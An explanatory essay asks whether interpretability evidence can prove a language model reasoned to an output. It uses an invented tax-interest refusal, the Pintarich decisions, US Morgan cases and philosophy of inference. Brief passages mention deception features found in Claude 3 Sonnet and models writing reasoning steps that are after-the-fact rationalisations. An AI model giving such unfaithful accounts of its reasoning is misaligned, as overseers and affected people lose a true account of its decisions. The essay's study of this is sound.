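# Whether interpretability evidence can establish reasoning behind neural network outputs

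## Neural networks, features and the claim that an output was reasoned

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and many systems that score or sort people's applications. Researchers can identify internal patterns that respond to things a person can name, such as a city or a bug in code, and can show that some of these patterns affect the network's output.

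Whether an output was reasoned can matter in administrative law, where how an official reached a decision is often as open to review as the result. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a dispute over interest on a tax debt, Australia's Full Federal Court held that a decision needs a mental process behind it. When a network supplies the result, evidence from inside the network might show that reasoning produced it, or might support only a much weaker claim.

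### A refused request

An invented case illustrates the difference. Dana Reid, a self-employed plasterer, pays an $18,000 tax bill five months late. Australian law automatically adds interest to late tax, and at the early 2026 rate of 10.65 per cent a year, hers comes to about $800. She writes to ask the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) to "remit" the interest, the statute's term for cancelling it. She explains that she spent three weeks in hospital in the month the tax fell due and paid once work picked up again. She attaches no documents. A language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, processes her letter and outputs the single word "refuse", and the ATO sends her a refusal.

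Reid challenges the model's output. The agency's engineers then run an interpretability tool on the model's processing of her letter, and the tool lists two features, "late payment" and "no hardship shown", as the main influences on the output. The agency argues that this proves the model considered her request.

The invented case relies on a real provision, section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953. The Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026), a review of how the ATO handles requests to cancel interest, reprints it. The Commissioner may cancel interest on a late payment only if "satisfied" that one of several conditions is met. One is that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable action to limit it. Another is that she did cause it but took reasonable action, and cancelling the interest would be fair and reasonable. The Commissioner may also cancel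 interest in special circumstances or where doing so is "otherwise appropriate".

Reid's letter is hard to assess. The ATO's *Examples of GIC remission requests* (2026) includes a sole trader who lost income because of a hospital stay and later set up a payment plan. The ATO cancelled her interest, formally called the general interest charge (GIC). Another example is a company whose director fell ill for four months. The ATO refused that request, partly because the company had not shown how the illness stopped it from paying. An officer who took Reid's request seriously would have to work out how much of a five-month delay three weeks in hospital can explain.

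She also has little else to argue about. The Tax Ombudsman notes that no tribunal can reconsider the merits of a refusal, so her formal remedy is a court case about whether the decision was lawful. The ATO refused about 30,000 of the 126,000 requests it received in the 2025 financial year. The ATO (2023) describes existing automated processes that cancel interest below a small threshold, but comparing an amount with a threshold takes no judgement about anybody's illness.

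The agency's argument has some merit. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a brochure from the company that makes the Claude models, presents interpretability to businesses as a future "audit trail" for individual outputs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) goes further, arguing that the human official is the true black box. When a claims examiner turns down a disability application, nobody can check that the written reasons match the examiner's actual thinking, whereas interpretability could in theory let overseers examine an AI system's actual reasoning. A human officer might not have treated Reid any better. According to the Tax Ombudsman, a 2024 ATO review of how staff handled phone requests found that they had not considered the cause of the delay in 42 per cent of decisions. The Ombudsman adds that this does not make those decisions wrong; an outcome can be correct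 even if nobody considered the factor that mattered.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a long calculation. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, passes the total on if it is positive and passes on zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting millions or billions of them a little at a time until the network does well at its task. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, engineers therefore know every piece of the arithmetic but not why it results in the behaviour they see.

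A language model first splits a letter like Reid's into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer uses these lists to compute numbers that it adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so the word "hospital" near the top of the letter can affect the computation at the end. Blocks of neurons transform the information at each token. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. For Reid's letter, "refuse" had the highest probability.

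The intermediate numbers that the network computes are its activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed, they differ from one letter to the next. If the model did anything with the details of Reid's request, the activations must contain traces of it. Unlike researchers who study brains, investigators can record every activation, silence or stimulate any neuron, and run the same letter again.

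### From neurons to features

Looking for a single "hardship" neuron mostly fails, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that web browsers send to websites.

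The usual explanation for neurons with more than one meaning is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. Anthropic's brochure compares this to the alphabet, where letters rarely mean anything except in combination. Bricken and colleagues illustrate a second cause with a small calculation. In their example, one neuron can only be on or off, and there are four kinds of text, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly but guesses among three words the rest of the time, and its average error (on the measure used in training) is 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the error falls to 0.69. Training lowers error, so the neuron ends up with two meanings.

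Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activation that responds to something a person can name, and in practice it is a fixed mixture of neurons. Finding the right mixtures is hard because the same activations can have more than one exact explanation. Suppose a network has just two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4 on Reid's letter, and three features: "hospital" is neuron 1 alone, "tax agent" is neuron 2 alone, and "late payment" mixes the two neurons in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. "Hospital" could be on at strength 3 with "tax agent" at strength 4, or "late payment" could be on at strength 5 with both others off, and the activations alone are not enough to determine which.

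A sparse autoencoder settles it with a preference for few and weak features. It is a second, smaller kind of network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. One half of it, the encoder, turns an activation vector **x** (the list of neuron readings) into feature strengths *f*. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the readings from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

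Each **d** is the mixture of neurons that belongs to one feature, scaled to length one, and **b** is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. In the two-neuron example, both explanations reconstruct the readings perfectly, but their total strengths are 5 and 7, so the autoencoder would favour "late payment" alone. This preference is usually sensible because any one text concerns few of the things a network can represent, but it may be wrong for a letter that does mention a hospital.

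Bricken and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations at the layer they studied. That is impressive for such a large model, but the features may leave up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether features are the real parts of a model or a convenient description.

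The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. A researcher, or more often another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "No hardship shown". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores researchers use to grade these descriptions do not separate trained networks from networks with random weights, so the scores deserve some suspicion.

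### What an investigator can do

Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at "refuse" can attribute, read, intervene or ask. Attributing means giving each input or feature a share of the responsibility for the output, as the agency's tool did. Reading means training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover information from the activations, such as whether the writer of a letter has been ill. Intervening means changing an activation and observing what happens to the output. Anthropic did this when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in response to almost any query. Asking means using the model's own account, which it may write after the answer or, as a chain of thought, before it.

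Attribution methods, probes and asking the model for its reasoning yield different kinds of evidence, and researchers openly acknowledge the shortfalls. Established attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME explain how sensitive an output is to its inputs but not the mechanism that computes it, according to Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can find in the activations from information that the model causally uses. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) points to evidence that the reasoning steps a model writes can be after-the-fact rationalisations that play no causal part in its answer.

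*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this variety to differences in what researchers wanted to know. Many attribution methods came out of work on why a model made a particular decision. Later "mechanistic" work is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. The agency used a tool for finding which features mattered to one output, but drew a conclusion about how the model dealt with the request.

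### Driving an output and reasoning to it

"These features drove the output" is a causal claim. It means "refuse" would have become less likely if the "no hardship shown" feature had been weaker while the model processed Reid's letter. An attribution tool only estimates this effect, and confirming it would require an intervention. Even if the agency has run one and confirmed the effect, "the model reasoned to the output" is a stronger claim. In any ordinary sense of "reasoned", it means the model took the facts in the letter, worked out something that followed from them, and refused because of what it had worked out.

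The causal claim can hold without any reasoning. A short script could count the days between the due date and the payment, check whether the taxpayer attached a document, and print "refuse" if the payment was late and the document is missing. Lateness and the missing document cause this output, since changing either one would change it. But the script would not have considered Reid's request, because it would have refused her even if she had written that she spent the five months in a coma.

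A language model is vastly more complicated than the script, but it can still contain something that works like the script, so its complexity does not help the agency much. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss a similar medical example, taken from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper abdomen, and the model has to name one further symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", as a doctor might. It may have given this answer simply because the words in the prompt tend to occur near those words in medical texts. Or it may have identified the disease, preeclampsia, and gone from the disease to its other symptoms. Queloz and Beckmann point out that to tell which happened, one has to know which features activate which, as well as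 which features are active.

Reid's letter leaves the same two possibilities open. "Late payment" and "no hardship shown" may have led the model directly to "refuse", because refusals tended to follow similar letters in its training data. Or the model may have first reached an intermediate conclusion, for example that three weeks in hospital cannot explain a five-month delay, and refused because of it. A list of the two strongest drivers could be the same in both cases.

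"Late payment", one of the features on the agency's list, is an odd reason for refusing. The interest charge exists because people pay late, so practically everyone who asks the ATO to cancel it has paid late, including the 96,000 whose requests the office granted in 2025. The feature can still drive the output. Silencing it may stop the model from processing the letter as a request about interest at all, in which case "refuse" may well disappear.

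"No hardship shown" sounds much better for the agency, in good part because the wording suggests that an officer looked for evidence of hardship and found none. The feature behind the phrase might respond to any letter that comes without attachments. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that the existence of a feature does not show which of them is happening.

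The agency's list of features gives a court little reason to believe that the model reasoned rather than worked like the script, or the reverse. A model that carefully weighed Reid's illness against the statute would have features that drove its output, quite possibly these two, and the agency would have got much the same list from a model that worked like the script.

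## What courts mean by a mental process behind a decision

Dana Reid would rely on a case about the same interest charge and the same statutory section. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, a businessman who had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years, owed the ATO $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 of this was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant wrote to ask the ATO to cancel all the interest.

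### The letter of 8 December 2014

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), in the Federal Court of Australia, the trial judge, Justice Tracey, described what happened next. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to cancel interest on the Deputy Commissioner's behalf. He and Pintarich spoke by phone on 4 or 5 December but had different understandings of what they had agreed. According to Celantano's note of the call, he asked for the full $821,762.75 in tax "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered him saying that if the money arrived by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich wanted the terms in writing to take to his bank.

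The ATO sent the letter on Monday 8 December. Celantano had entered some details into a computer template for standard letters, and he did not read the letter it produced. In the letter, the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest came to be included. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on 30 January. If the letter meant what it appeared to mean, the ATO had given up about $318,000.

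The ATO maintained that it had not given up any of the interest. It continued to consider the request and refused most of it in May 2015. A year later it cancelled part of the interest, partly because of the wrong advice in the letter. Pintarich challenged this last decision even though it partly favoured him. He argued that the ATO could exercise its power over the interest only once, and that it had done so in December 2014. Both sides accepted that the 2016 decision could not stand if the ATO had already decided to cancel the interest, so the court had to decide whether it had.

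### The two elements of a decision

Pintarich lost at trial and, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), lost his appeal to the Federal Court of Australia by two judges to one. All three appeal judges agreed with him that, on the letter's natural meaning, the lump sum settled both the tax and the interest. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to cancel interest under section 8AAG needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that ...". The letter could serve as the manifestation, but nobody at the ATO had reached a conclusion about the interest.

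The majority took these two elements from Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (1999), a refugee case. On 12 June 1998 a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed his decision and handed it to staff for processing. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more submissions. Justice Finn held that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then turning it into a decision by an overt act, after which the decision-maker can no longer revisit the conclusion at will. Signing the decision and handing it over was such an act, so the submissions came too late for the member to consider. On appeal, all three judges accepted Finn's statement but disagreed about how it applied to the facts.

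Nobody in Semunigus doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case, so Finn only needed a test for the overt act. In Pintarich, the overt act was clear and the dispute was about the mental process. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply Finn's general statement to a decision about interest.

Neither case contains much of a definition, because neither court had to decide how little thinking would be enough. In Semunigus the parties agreed that there had been a mental process, and in Pintarich there had been none about the interest. Justice Tracey gave the fullest description, and the majority relied on it. He said that to cancel the interest, an officer would have had to consider the request and the reasons for it, decide whether any of the conditions in section 8AAG applied, and satisfy himself that he had the authority to act. Tracey also described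 the process as one of deliberation, assessment or analysis. Celantano had done none of this by 8 December.

Section 8AAG itself imposes a mental requirement, since it requires an officer to be "satisfied" of certain conditions. The majority noted that there was no sign Celantano had been satisfied of any of them, but did not base their conclusion on that. In their view, the ATO had made no decision, regardless of what the statute required an officer to be satisfied of. Their test therefore applies beyond this tax provision, though they accepted that Finn's statement may not suit every issue.

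### Thinking about the right question

Celantano spoke to Pintarich and to the accountant, and considered whether the ATO should give Pintarich until the end of January to pay. In his notes, he justified the arrangement by quoting an ATO practice statement on what officers should consider, such as the taxpayer's finances and past dealings with the office. He concluded that Pintarich should have the time, and the majority accepted this as a real conclusion. But they held that the interest was a separate matter and "required its own conclusion".

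A mental process therefore has to concern the question that the decision answers. Even if the engineers could prove that the model inferred from scattered remarks in Reid's letter that she had since paid the tax in full, that inference would help the ATO no more than Celantano's conclusion about the payment date, because it does not answer the question about the delay under section 8AAG.

Judges can disagree about how finely to divide the questions. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that the payment arrangement and the interest were intertwined, because the interest request was the only matter before Celantano and the payment arrangement grew out of a conversation about it. Kerr also found it artificial for the ATO to treat one part of the letter as its decision and disown the rest. The majority's division seems better supported, because Celantano's own note describes the ATO as still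 considering the interest while Pintarich pays the tax. But a less careful note might not have separated the two questions. Similar arguments would arise over a model if an investigator found that the network had computed the answer to a question close to the statutory one but not quite the same.

### How the court knew

The courts used ordinary evidence to determine what Celantano had been thinking. He testified that he had made no decision about the interest. He had believed he could not make one, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to $75,000. The law set no such limit, but his mistaken belief made his account more credible. His notes of the phone calls, written at the time, described the interest as still under review. The last note was from Friday 5 December, and the letter went out the following Monday. Justice Tracey thought it unlikely that Celantano had made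 up his mind over the weekend.

For comparison, the file also contains a memorandum from April 2015, when Celantano did consider the interest. In it, he recited the facts for a more senior officer, made findings on each of the criteria in section 8AAG and recommended that the ATO refuse most of the request. A court could easily have established from this memorandum that somebody had thought about the interest by then.

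The ATO gave this evidence to prove that its own officer had not reached a conclusion. Kerr objected to letting an agency disown its letter in this way. The majority replied that the circumstances were unusual, and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter announcing a decision did not reflect a real conclusion. Without such evidence, a court may well assume that somebody reached the conclusion in the letter.

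Reid's position differs because no officer handled her request. If the ATO admits this, she does not need a witness like Celantano to prove that no person reached a conclusion about her illness. The agency can meet the majority's test only by arguing that the model's processing was the mental process. It has no testimony or case notes to support this, only the activations and whatever an interpretability tool can show about them.

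Even with excellent evidence that a language model reasoned, the ATO would still need a legal basis for treating that reasoning as the Commissioner's. The majority asked whether the Deputy Commissioner or any of his delegates had reached a conclusion. Nobody suggested that the template software had, so the judges did not consider whether a machine's processing could count as mental, which is partly a question about what reasoning is. But they looked for the conclusion in the mind of a person with legal authority to reach it. A language model would not be the Commissioner or a delegate, even if it reasoned flawlessly about Reid's three weeks in hospital.

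Pintarich lost the benefit of a favourable letter because the letter was not a decision. The same finding would help Reid, whose request the ATO refused. It would not get her $800 back, but her request would still be awaiting an answer.

### Decisions without a mental process

Kerr would have decided the case for Pintarich. He agreed that Finn had fairly described what a decision generally involves, but thought the description might soon be "an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he wrote that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". He thought the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies changed how they make decisions.

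Kerr proposed that a court judge the matter from outside, by asking whether the conduct arose within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, he had authority over the request, and the letter looked like an answer to it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. That official has still made a decision, though not the one he intended. Kerr argued that letting officials disown such letters by citing their private intentions would undermine basic principles of administrative law. Pintarich's bank had also lent him money because of the letter.

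Kerr is persuasive about people who rely on official letters. His remarks about fully automated decisions carry less authority, because they come from a dissent and the case did not involve such a decision. A person with authority had chosen a template and filled it in. Still, under Kerr's approach the refusal Reid received would almost certainly be a decision, since the ATO sent it in answer to her request and anyone would take it for one. She would then have to argue that the decision was unlawful. Kerr distinguished a valid decision from a "purported" one, which has the form of a decision but which a court may set aside. The thinking behind the refusal would therefore matter to whether the decision was lawful rather than to whether it existed, and Reid could still complain that nobody had considered her illness.

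Kerr and Pintarich both drew on Polo Enterprises Australia v Shire of Broome (2015), a Western Australian case. Two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on Cable Beach at the same time in May 2014. The shire granted one application without separately deciding to refuse the other, and the unsuccessful organisation sought review of the refusal. Chief Justice Martin held that the shire had implicitly refused one permit by granting the other, and that it would be wrong to read Finn as requiring mental engagement in every case.

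The majority in Pintarich saw no conflict with Polo, where the issue was whether there was a "decision" for the purposes of a statute that gave rights of review, and the facts were peculiar. The shire in Polo had considered who should have the beach, and once it chose one applicant, the refusal of the other followed logically. In Pintarich, giving a taxpayer until January to pay did not imply that he owed no interest. Nor does a refusal of Reid's request follow from anything else that an ATO officer decided. Polo shows that one piece of thinking can sometimes support two decisions, but it offers little support for the view that a decision can have no thinking behind it.

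In October 2018, Australia's highest court, the High Court, declined to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it left the majority's test in place. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is. Huggins particularly doubted the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare, citing a 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that authorised computers to make decisions. The count is good evidence that automation was spreading, but weaker evidence of more cases like Pintarich, because an agency with such a provision does not have to show a mental process.

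### The Morgan cases

American courts have dealt with the thinking behind official decisions for much longer, and have been more reluctant to look for proof of it. The leading cases arose after the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that livestock traders could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. In Morgan v United States (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court held that, if the complaint was true, the traders had not received the hearing that the statute required.

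Hughes did not mean this literally, since he allowed an examiner to take the evidence and assistants to sift and analyse it. But he required the official who made the decision to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it. That requirement is quite close to Justice Tracey's description of what Celantano would have had to do.

During the dispute, which lasted years, the traders' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. When the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, Justice Frankfurter held that the Secretary should never have had to answer such questions. He reasoned that courts do not examine judges about how they reached their judgments, and that they owe officials similar respect. The Court allowed some exceptions in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe (1971).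 If officials made formal findings at the time, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them about their thinking. Without such findings, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

American law requires officials to consider the evidence but restricts the most direct way of proving that an official ignored it. The Australian judges did not face this restriction with Celantano, whose own agency relied on his testimony. Frankfurter's reasons for the restriction may not apply to a language model, since inspecting its activations does not require a cabinet secretary to testify, and nobody owes the model the respect due to a judge. But the duty in Morgan falls on the official who decides. If that official adopts a model's output, even perfect knowledge of the model's processing would not show whether the official considered any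 evidence.

A court can also hold a government responsible for a tool's output without examining how the tool produced it. In May 2026, an American court ruled on humanities grants that officials had screened with ChatGPT, and it treated the tool's output as the government's own. A court can attribute output this way without deciding whether ChatGPT reasoned about a grant or merely reacted to words in its description.

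### Laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Australia's Parliament often makes the attribution in advance through deeming provisions, which are statutory rules that treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as a government agency's. According to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in a submission to a Senate committee titled *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, federal statutes contained 46 provisions of this general kind by 2024. They complain that Parliament added these provisions piecemeal, many without any safeguards.

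Brennan and colleagues were writing about a bill to amend the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Proposed section 59B(4) would let the head of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretionary decisions.

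Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The most detailed account of section 59B is the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which describes the bill as it went to the Senate. The Senate then made further changes, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none about automation. The provisions on automation therefore very probably became law as the memorandum describes them.

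Apart from section 59B(4), the scheme suggests that Parliament does not believe programs can have a state of mind. That subsection, read alone, seems to support the ATO's argument about Reid, because it treats programs as able to take action that involves forming a state of mind.

Before a program can take an action that involves a judgement or a state of mind, the chief executive must make a written instrument listing particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. In the Parliament of Australia memorandum's example, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes", E to H always lead to "no", and any other case goes to a human being. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect, and that the outcomes are consistent with how the chief executive could decide. Under section 59B(5), the program's action then counts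 as the chief executive's own.

The memorandum applies this to a claim for payment. The agency may pay only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim meets certain requirements, such as arriving in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so the law counts this as a matter of judgement, even though the program only has to compare two dates. The script that could refuse Reid by counting days and looking for an attachment would fit this scheme better than a language model would.

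The law therefore does without a mental process in the individual case, rather than attributing one to the machine, and relies on a person having done the thinking beforehand. The chief executive does go through a mental process when considering what should happen to every claim of a given kind, but that process doesn't reach a conclusion about any particular person's claim. The majority in Pintarich looked for a conclusion of that kind and could not find one. If a general rule were enough, the chief executive's rule would already supply the mental process, and there would be less need for section 59B(5).

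The limit to "objective" circumstances is not entirely firm, because it depends on whether a program can ascertain that the circumstance exists. In 2013, when the scheme began, a program could ascertain little beyond dates, amounts and boxes on a form. A language model can read a hospital letter and produce an answer to whether the illness explains a delay, so an ambitious chief executive might claim that a program can now ascertain this. The memorandum counts against that reading, since it reserves truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances for people. Brennan and colleagues object, with some reason, that such an important limit should not depend on an instrument that Parliament cannot veto. They propose that the law should generally keep discretion, evaluative judgement and states of mind out of automation, except where a person clearly benefits.

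An output covered by a deeming provision can still be challenged. Courts can review decisions under the NDIS scheme, and the chief executive can replace a program's action with a better one. But a dispute over a failed claim would then be about whether the program followed the instrument, or whether the instrument followed the statute. To answer the first question, a court would compare the output with the rule. It would not need to find out whether the program had reasoned, because the statute does not require the program to reason.

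Parliament has not settled on one approach. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that an aged care bill had passed the Senate but not the lower house by July 2026. Under the bill, tools that classify how much support an older person needs would have to aid human assessors' judgement, not replace it. The government has also asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies.

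For now, much depends on the wording of each statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation, distinguishes decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that call for judgement. Section 8AAG clearly calls for judgement, since it refers to what is "fair and reasonable" and "otherwise appropriate", and it does not mention computers. If no other provision treats the model's output as the Commissioner's, the ATO has to defend Reid's refusal under Pintarich. It would then need to identify, somewhere in the processing of her letter, a conclusion about her five-month delay and the reasoning that led to it.

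## What would have to be true for an output to come from reasoning

Philosophers who study reasoning face much the same problem with people that the ATO faces with its model. A person's thoughts constantly cause other thoughts, but only some of these transitions are reasoning. With an account of the difference, the ATO's engineers would know what to look for in the model's processing of Dana Reid's letter.

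### Causes and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) explains that philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the "basing relation". Someone can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. For example, an officer might know that Reid attached no documents, which is a fair ground for doubting her account, but doubt it only because of a grudge against a plasterer who once overcharged him.

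The usual objection to saying that a belief rests on whatever caused it is that a cause can produce a belief in the wrong way, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline and believes that he sees her. In his surprise he drops his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

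The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose the word "hospital" leads the model to process Reid's letter as a complaint about medical care, which the ATO does not handle, so the model outputs "refuse". The hospital stay is then a cause of the refusal, but the model has not considered whether her illness excuses the delay.

Boghossian thinks that requiring a more direct route from cause to belief doesn't fix the proposal either. He imagines a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks "yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first.

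Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes several alternatives to the causal account. On a dispositional account, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to give up or revise the belief if they lost the reason. To apply this to Reid's refusal, engineers would delete a fact from her letter and see whether the output changed, which is just a test for drivers. McCain (2012) defends a causal account that draws on the interventionist theory of causation, which explains causes in terms of what would happen if someone changed them. Interpretability researchers rely on the same idea when they change an activation.

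Blake-Turner reports in a guide to the debate that causal theories remain popular despite deviant chains, and that their defenders increasingly combine them with dispositions. Evidence about causes can at least rule out a proposed reason. If Reid's hospital stay made no difference to the output, and no other cause was standing in for it, then any causal theory implies that the refusal did not rest on it.

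### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

According to Boghossian, the depressive lacks a view about how his two thoughts are related. He does not take his own fun to show anything about suffering. Under what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes the premises to support it and draws it because she does. An officer who reasons his way to refusing Reid must therefore take the shortness of her hospital stay to count against her request.

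The condition helps explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person cannot see that without going through the long proof. The condition also distinguishes a mathematician, who would be alarmed to learn that her premises only make her conclusion likely, from a scientist, who need not be.

It is much harder to say what taking is. If it were a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, the person would seem to need another inference to get from all these beliefs to the conclusion, and so on without end. Such a belief also seems too sophisticated for children. In one of Boghossian's examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding elsewhere. The boy is reasoning, but he probably has no beliefs about premises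 and conclusions.

Boghossian thinks it more promising to say that the thinker follows a rule of inference. But to follow a rule such as "answer every email immediately", a person seems to have to grasp what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer. Drawing that conclusion is itself an inference, so the explanation seems circular, and Boghossian finds no way to avoid this. He therefore treats rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse further, and he suspects that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

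If he is right, the ATO's engineers do not know what to look for. But some of his critics think he set the standard too high. Wright (2012) would drop the Taking Condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that an account of inference does not need it. Dropping it avoids the regress, but the critics then need another way to explain why the depressive is not inferring.

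### Following a rule

In *Comments on Boghossian*, the Oxford philosopher Broome (2012) agrees with Boghossian that reasoning is following rules, but thinks he can explain what that involves. He compares adding 68 and 57 with picking a number at random. Two people might both say "125", each because they are disposed to, but the answer seems right to the person who is adding. Broome sees this more as a readiness for correction than as a feeling. If she checked the sum and got a different number, she would stop thinking her answer was right, whereas the person who picked a number has nothing to check.

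On this account, to reason is to follow a rule in operating on the contents of one's attitudes (the things one believes or intends) and so arrive at a new attitude. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, extends the account to practical reasoning, which ends in an intention and which Boghossian deliberately leaves aside. Broome pairs each content with the kind of attitude it belongs to, because intending to run a marathon is different from predicting that one will. His version suits Reid's case better because an officer who refuses a request does something as well as believing something.

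Mistaken reasoning counts as reasoning on Broome's account. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) makes a similar point about the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who argues that ill people pay late and Reid paid late, so she must have been ill, is following a rule, although a bad one. A badly reasoned refusal would still have come from reasoning, and the fairness of a refusal doesn't show that it came from reasoning.

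The engineers could test parts of this. For Broome, the right answer by a person's own rule is the one that would keep coming up if she repeated the process several times. The engineers could run Reid's letter through the model a hundred times and count the refusals. They could also point out an error and see whether the model corrects it. The count alone would prove little, because a script that checks only dates and attachments would refuse Reid every time. A correction would be better evidence, though of how the model responds to criticism rather than of how it produced the original refusal.

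### Inference without awareness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, require less for inference than Boghossian or Broome do. They treat inference as a psychological process that is often quick and unconscious, and they distinguish it mainly from association. They cite an experiment in which people saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. Flashing p primed them for q, but flashing q instead did not prime them for p. A mere association between p and q would normally work in both directions.

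On their account, a transition between two mental representations is an inference if the representations have parts that combine somewhat as words do in a sentence, the system's architecture includes a rule that applies to them because of how their parts combine, and nothing else is responsible for the transition. One sign of inference is that evidence can change it. People who learned that bananas are red would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association between two thoughts can persist despite such evidence, and weakens only when one thought repeatedly occurs without the other.

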